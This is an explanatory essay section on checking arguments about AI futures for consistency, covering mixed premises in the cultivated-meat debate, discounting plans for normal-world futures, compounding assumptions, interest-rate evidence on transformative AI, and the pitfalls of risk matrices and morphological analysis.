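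Even with a formal method, people are still tempted to invent reasons, because those who choose the futures often have a favourite policy. It helps to have a rival, or someone with no stake in the plan, choose some of the futures. Advocates can also name in advance the quadrant where their work does worst and estimate how badly it does there. In the invented table, a pause does worst in the transformative and safe quadrant, where it loses 8 points.

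## Keeping an argument consistent across quadrants

An argument about AI can fail even if every premise is plausible, because one premise may describe a future where AI is transformative and another a future where it stays limited. Byrnes, for example, complains about AIs that are supposed to be both closely supervised and too fast for anyone to supervise. Either description could be true of some future AI, but a plan can't rely on both at once.

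A dispute among animal advocates shows how easily this happens. It concerns *cultivated meat*, which companies grow from animal cells without slaughtering animals.

### Cheap meat under today's laws

Many advocates hope that AI will make cultivated meat cheaper than meat from farms. *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* argues that this could happen within a few years, but that meat companies might get the product banned first. It suggests that advocates could move from campaigning about diet and welfare to campaigning for the acceptance of cultivated meat. According to *AI does not absolve us of helping animals*, Lewis Bollard, who makes grants for farm animal welfare, similarly said in an interview that cultural and political barriers would remain even if AGI invented excellent substitutes for meat. By March 2026, five American states had already banned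 cultivated meat and three more had banned it temporarily.

In *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That*, Dickens (2026) objects to predicting a technological revolution that leaves regulators unchanged. He sorts the world into three futures elsewhere, but here he considers only two plausible. In one, AI progress slows because it hits a natural limit or people decide to stop it. In the other, superintelligence makes the world unrecognisable, with digital minds and self-replicating space probes. He finds it implausible that AI would be transformative but factory farming would continue.

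Dickens thinks advocates treat AGI as a way to speed up research that would solve the biology of cultivated meat and leave everything else unchanged. But an AI that could do a biologist's work better and more cheaply could also do the work of a campaigner or a food inspector. If AIs think 100 times as fast as people, he expects them to develop in roughly five years what would take people centuries. Even if AI stopped at the level of a person in the top 1%, he would expect almost everyone to lose their jobs, and he doubts that today's political system would survive that.

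One post that Dickens criticises sets such upheavals aside because existing institutions are easier to analyse. He replies that assuming institutions won't change "is still a prediction". If analysts need a simple assumption, he would rather suppose that a single superintelligence governs the world according to a written constitution. He considers this unlikely too, but more likely than no change. It is also easier to study, because only the text of the constitution matters.

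The strength of his objection depends on how closely the two premises are tied to different futures. Suppose there is a 40% chance of transformative AI, and the two premises are independent within each kind of future.

| Invented probabilities | If AI is transformative (40%) | If AI is limited (60%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes cultivated meat cheap | 90% | 10% | 42% |
| Today's regulators still decide what people may sell | 5% | 95% | 59% |
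| Both | 4.5% | 9.5% | 7.5% |

Each premise has roughly a 50% chance of being true, but the chance that both are true is only 7.5%. Multiplying the two overall figures would give 25%, but that wrongly assumes the premises are independent, which is the same mistake as assuming the grid's two axes are. About three quarters of the 7.5% comes from limited AI, so a campaign against bans would be useful mainly if AI turned out not to be transformative.

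An advocate could reply that regulators have a 50% chance of staying in charge even if AI is transformative, which would raise the combined chance to 24%. The two sides disagree mainly about a single conditional probability, which neither usually states.

### Whether a middle future is possible

Several readers thought Dickens had left out too much. One imagined AI that replaces all programmers and helps with most mathematical research, but never learns to do laboratory work or investigative journalism. Such AI might be transformative without being superintelligent or even general. Dickens thinks this is conceivable but very unlikely to last, because programming and mathematics are the skills that speed up AI research. An AI that good at them would soon help build one that could do the rest.

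Another reader compared the problem to forecasting from 1965, when people might have been baffled by a future with powerful pocket computers but no human travel beyond the Moon. Technologies that are possible in theory can stall for practical reasons, so superintelligence may not deliver everything on Dickens's list. A third reader pointed out that if AI is aligned, people will still be around, and many of them like their food to seem natural. They might still want meat from animals however cheap the alternative became.

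The Industrial Revolution is also a reason to doubt that transformation destroys every institution. Britain kept its monarchy, its established church and a reformed version of its Parliament. But the Industrial Revolution took generations, and steam engines couldn't do legislators' work. A middle future is therefore fairly plausible if AI takes decades to become transformative and only just passes the threshold. It is much less plausible if superintelligence arrives within a few years, which is the case Dickens has in mind.

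Xia (2025), in *Reflections on AI Safety vs. AI x Animals without a clear conclusion*, supposes that doom and utopia each have a 5% chance. In the 90% of futures in between, life could be tolerable for people but still terrible for animals, perhaps because AI has made factory farms more efficient. Someone who cared about animals would have reason to focus on those futures, unless doom were more than 18 times as bad (90 ÷ 5) or easier to do something about. Xia acknowledges that much of the 90% may be futures without AGI, where AI changes little. Those futures call for ordinary animal advocacy, so anyone who uses Xia's argument first has to divide the 90% into limited and transformative futures.

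A report can avoid the problem by stating which future it is about. Rethink Priorities' *AI and Cultivated Meat* (2026) assumes that neither AGI nor transformative AI arrives in the next five years. It looks no further ahead because the chance of transformative AI after that is too large to ignore. On this assumption, it finds that AI could help design the nutrient liquid that cells grow in and predict how cells will behave in larger tanks, if companies share enough data. It finds little that AI could do about bans or hostile customers. Rethink Priorities therefore recommends that funders work to prevent further bans, since political obstacles will become relatively more important as technical ones shrink.

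This is nearly the same advice that Dickens criticises, but here both premises describe the same future. The report also lists early transformative AI as one way it could be wrong. Dickens objects to advocates who predict a revolution and then plan as if it will affect only one industry, not to traditional advocacy aimed at a future without AGI.

### Discounting plans for a normal world

Lizka Vaintrob and Ben West, whose recommendations Dickens partly endorses, use a simple method to avoid applying a plan's assumptions to the wrong future. They divide time into a "normal(ish)" era, which people can imagine by adjusting today's world, and a transformed era, in which most present assumptions fail. They count the benefits of a plan designed for the normal era only until the transformation, and treat later benefits as roughly zero unless someone can give a specific reason why the effects would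 last.

For example, animal charities persuade food companies to promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens. An estimate for one Polish campaign assumed that such promises would stay relevant for a median of 37 years. Vaintrob and West's rough alternative, which allows for AI, gives 9 years. A company that no longer employs people might not feel bound by its old promises, or might not sell eggs at all.

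Nobody knows when the transformation will happen, so the discount has to be gradual. If the normal era has a 10% chance of ending each year, a benefit ten years away is worth only 35% of its full value (0.9¹⁰). Someone who expects transformation much later might use 3% instead. The table compares two campaigns that each help the same number of animals in every year they have an effect.

| Years of benefit | No discount | 3% a year | 10% a year |
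|---|---|---|---|
| Five years, starting at once | 5 | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| Ten years, starting after a decade | 10 | 6.3 | 2.0 |

The slower campaign is better at 3% and worse at 10%, so two charities with the same values and the same evidence about hens could choose different campaigns because they disagree about AI.

Counting later benefits as zero may be reasonable even though the transformed era could contain far more animals than the present one. Vaintrob and West reject the argument that such high stakes justify a plan with a tiny chance of mattering. Without a specific reason to expect good effects, they think harm is about as likely as benefit. For instance, one declaration on the rights of nature would protect every being from changes to its genes. If AI enforced this rule permanently, nobody could ever breed farm animals that feel less pain.

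The rule can also discourage useful work, because people seldom have firm evidence about such a strange future. So Vaintrob and West still want some researchers to look for decisions that could become permanent, such as a law that keeps farms running after people have stopped eating meat.

### Assuming a convenient future

Another mistake is to assume the same future throughout an argument, but to choose that future because one's plan works there. Such an argument can be consistent, but it is about a world that probably won't exist.

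Yudkowsky warned against taking lucky assumptions for granted in a 2022 post that half-jokingly announced "Death With Dignity" as his institute's new strategy. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* summarises his position as being that humanity is very likely doomed because nobody has a plausible plan for alignment. A researcher who believes this will be tempted to make a lucky assumption, since nothing seems to help without it. Yudkowsky thought that doing this even once was risky, and that researchers who do it repeatedly doom their own work because they stop working on the problem that people actually face.

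Suppose a ten-year research programme on AI safety will succeed only if five things are true:

- Superintelligence is at least ten years away.
- Developers still use today's training methods when it arrives.
- The researchers solve their problem in time.
- The leading companies adopt the solution.
- No careless rival builds superintelligence first.

If each has a 70% chance, given that the ones above it are true, the chance that all five are true is

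0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.168,

or about 17%. Every assumption is more likely than not, but the programme will probably fail. A more modest project that needed only two of the assumptions and did half as much good would be the better choice, because 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.5 is about 0.25.

The condition "given that the ones above it are true" matters because multiplying chances that were estimated separately can give a badly wrong result. Five assumptions, each 70% likely, that always held or failed together would have a joint chance of 70%. Assumptions that conflict, such as cheap meat from superintelligence and unchanged regulators, can have a joint chance close to zero.

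Planning for an unlikely future can be sensible. The reply to Yudkowsky takes its title from card games, where a losing player looks for "outs", the cards that could still win the hand, and plays as if one of them will come. In some poker hands, 9 of the 46 unseen cards are outs, which gives the player about a 20% chance. Playing for that chance makes sense if every other card loses anyway. But someone planning for AI can't count the outs as a card player can, and may have overlooked a likelier way to win.

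Focusing on fairly normal futures is reasonable as long as people account for their low probability. One reader told Dickens that advocates may have most of their influence in those futures, since they can't do much about a very strange one. Dickens saw some merit in this argument, but it doesn't make normal futures any more likely. An advocate who forgets that may turn down a better plan for other futures.

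Yudkowsky also distinguished between two kinds of long shot: research that will probably fail but would help in the future he expects, and research that is slightly more likely to succeed but would help only in a luckier future. He wanted people to try both, but thought too few were trying the first. His view of how researchers should divide their time depends on his pessimism, so optimists have less reason to accept it. But optimists also need to multiply the probabilities of their assumptions, as when an accelerationist assumes that AI will be safe, that everyone will share the gains and that no government will abuse it.

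### Testing beliefs against interest rates

Financial markets offer a partial check on the belief that transformative AI is near. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that this belief should raise *real interest rates*, meaning what lenders earn after inflation. In a standard economic model,

r = ρ + δ + γg.

Here *r* is the real interest rate, ρ (rho) measures people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction and *g* is the growth of consumption per person. As in Jones's model, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

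People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. People who may not live to spend their savings also have less reason to save. In both cases, borrowers have to offer a higher interest rate to attract lenders. The table uses ρ = 1% and γ = 1.

| What people expect | Impatience | Extinction risk | Growth | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 1% | 0% | 2% | 3% |
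| Fast growth from AI | 1% | 0% | 10% | 11% |
| Ordinary growth and a dangerous AI | 1% | 5% | 2% | 8% |

A high interest rate can therefore be a sign of either safe or dangerous transformative AI, so the test only helps to tell transformative AI from limited AI. Share prices are harder to interpret, because fast growth would raise companies' profits, but higher interest rates would make those future profits worth less today, and extinction would make them worthless.

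Chow and colleagues checked the link between growth and interest rates with inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They point out that these are only correlations and that the data points overlap, so they also used surveys of professional forecasters and got similar results. The pattern holds only for long-term rates; over a year or two, high rates slow the economy. The data also come from economies that grew by a few percent a year, so the pattern may not hold at growth rates of 10% or 30%.

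Halperin, Mazlish and Chow had made the argument that January in a forum post, *AGI and the EMH* (2023). (EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect what investors know.) Because real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low, they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or markets were badly underestimating it. The same choice still applies while long-term real rates stay at or below the 3% that ordinary growth would produce.

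But the test can't rule out a moderate chance of transformative AI. Suppose investors see an 80% chance of ordinary growth and a 20% chance of 10% annual growth starting in ten years. In the same model, the 30-year real rate rises only from 3% to 3.6%, compared with about 8.3% if investors were certain of the fast growth. A bond gets most of its value from futures in which its owner is alive and not already rich, and ordinary futures still have an 80% chance. However extreme the alternative, a 20% chance of it can add at most about 0.7 percentage points to the 30-year rate. A 35% chance, roughly what the Forecasting Research Institute's experts give for 2040, can add at most 1.4. Real rates can move that much for other reasons, so low rates are good evidence only against the view that investors are nearly certain of transformation.

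Markets could also be wrong. An investor who thinks rates are too low may have to wait many years for others to agree, and one who correctly predicts extinction won't be alive to profit. Some people doubt that savers respond to extinction risk at all, since someone who borrowed and spent everything would be ruined if the world survived. This last objection affects only the extinction term, δ.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes a different objection, that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth meant only more of the same goods, extra money would matter less to people as they got richer. But if AI invented a treatment that added 50 healthy years to life, people might save more now to afford it. Interest rates could then rise less than the formula predicts, or even fall.

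The formula also helps find mixed premises in other arguments. Suppose a government owes a year's GDP, collects enough tax to cover everything except interest, and expects AI to bring growth of 10% a year. If it still pays 3% interest, its debt falls to 52% of GDP in ten years. But 3% is the interest rate that goes with 2% growth. The rate that goes with 10% growth is 11%, which would raise the debt to 109% of GDP over the same period. Existing loans at low fixed rates would limit the increase, but a budget that assumes both AI-driven growth and today's interest rate may overstate the savings.

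### What cut-offs hide

Even a consistent argument can go wrong when people turn its numbers into categories. Many organisations rank dangers with a *risk matrix*, a grid with probability on one axis and severity on the other, and colour the cells from green (low priority) to red (high priority). In "What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?" (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox set out three conditions the colours should meet to agree with the size of each risk (probability multiplied by severity).

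- *Weak consistency*: every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- *Betweenness*: a risk that gradually becomes more probable and more severe can't jump from green to red without passing through a colour in between.
- *Consistent colouring*: as far as possible, cells that contain equally large risks have the same colour.

A two-by-two matrix can violate these conditions. Suppose both axes run from 0 to 1, with a cut-off at 0.5. One scenario scores 0.45 for probability and 0.9 for severity, so its size is 0.405. Another scores 0.55 on both, so its size is only about 0.30. The second lands in the top cell, while the first ranks lower because its probability is below the cut-off. If only the top cell is red and the rest are green, the matrix breaks weak consistency.

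Colouring the two mixed cells yellow solves that problem, but two risks of nearly the same size can still be coloured green and red. A risk that scores 0.49 on both axes has a size of 0.24 and is green, while one that scores 0.51 on both has a size of 0.26 and is red. The colours are certain to rank two risks correctly only when one is red and the other is green. If scenarios were spread evenly over the grid, this would be true of only one pair in eight.

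Cox also found that a matrix can be worse than tossing a coin when more severe risks are less probable. For example, a risk with probability 0.6 and severity 0.15 would be yellow, while one with probability 0.35 and severity 0.4 would be green, even though the green risk is more than 50% larger. Estimates for AI follow this pattern, since experts give much lower probabilities to larger catastrophes.

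Unlike a risk matrix, the four quadrants show what kind of work each future calls for, not how urgent it is. But they have the same problem as a risk matrix when people use them to sort beliefs. Suppose one person thinks transformative AI has a 45% chance of arriving and, if it does, a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe. Another puts both figures at 55%. The first person thinks limited AI is more likely, so a strict sorting would put them in the limited row and assign them to consumer protection or cybersecurity. Yet their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from transformative AI is about 41%, compared with the second person's 30%. The payoff table avoids this mistake by using all four probabilities.

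### Adding more axes

More axes can separate futures that a two-by-two grid groups together. *Morphological analysis* combines possible answers to several questions, as GO-Science and CFG did for their scenarios, but it allows more than two values for each characteristic. For AI, the characteristics might include how quickly it improves, how many groups control it and whether it comes from today's methods or a new one. The grid would put an aligned AI that everyone can use in the same quadrant as one that three companies own, but an axis for control would separate them.

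To catch mixed premises, the method also has planners take the values two at a time and ask whether both could be true in the same future. The pair "AI does nearly all work" and "most people live on their wages" would fail. In the animal dispute, planners would have to judge openly whether superintelligence and today's food regulators could exist together, instead of assuming it without noticing.

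Fourteen characteristics with three or four values each produce more than 15 million combinations, but planners have to judge only about 1,000 pairs of values. Each combination contains 91 pairs, and a single impossible pair rules it out. Rejecting one pair in twenty, scattered at random, would eliminate about 99% of the combinations.

That would still leave more than 100,000 futures, far too many to plan for. A computer can group similar ones, but somebody has to choose how many groups there are and what counts as similar. A map of 15 million futures may therefore end up as five or six scenarios that depend on judgement as much as the original grid did. There are also too many combinations for anyone to give each one a sensible probability.

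Judging premises in pairs can also miss a contradiction among three. A plan might rest on three premises: only a developer that hurries can stay in the lead, the leading developer tests every model slowly, and that developer stays in the lead. Any two of these could be true together, but all three can't.

Planners also create a problem when they ask people to rate the danger of each characteristic separately and then combine the ratings. Rapid progress may be fairly safe if alignment is solved and disastrous if it isn't, so an average rating for "rapid progress" fits neither case. Extra axes are worth having when they separate futures that call for different actions. An animal charity might need an axis for whether people still eat meat, while a finance ministry could leave it out.

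### Checks for any argument about AI policy

- Write down which quadrant each premise comes from. If two premises come from different quadrants, look for a reason why both could be true at once.
- List what the argument assumes will stay the same, such as laws, wages or interest rates, and give each of these a probability too.
- Compare the date when the plan starts to work with the date when the argument expects AI to change the world.
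- Multiply the chances of all the assumptions, estimating each one as if the earlier ones were true.
- If the plan is for an unlikely future, check that its low probability is still in the calculation.
- Move each cut-off slightly. If the recommendation changes, go back to the numbers behind the categories.
- Ask what people would do with their own money if they believed the argument, and whether they are doing it.
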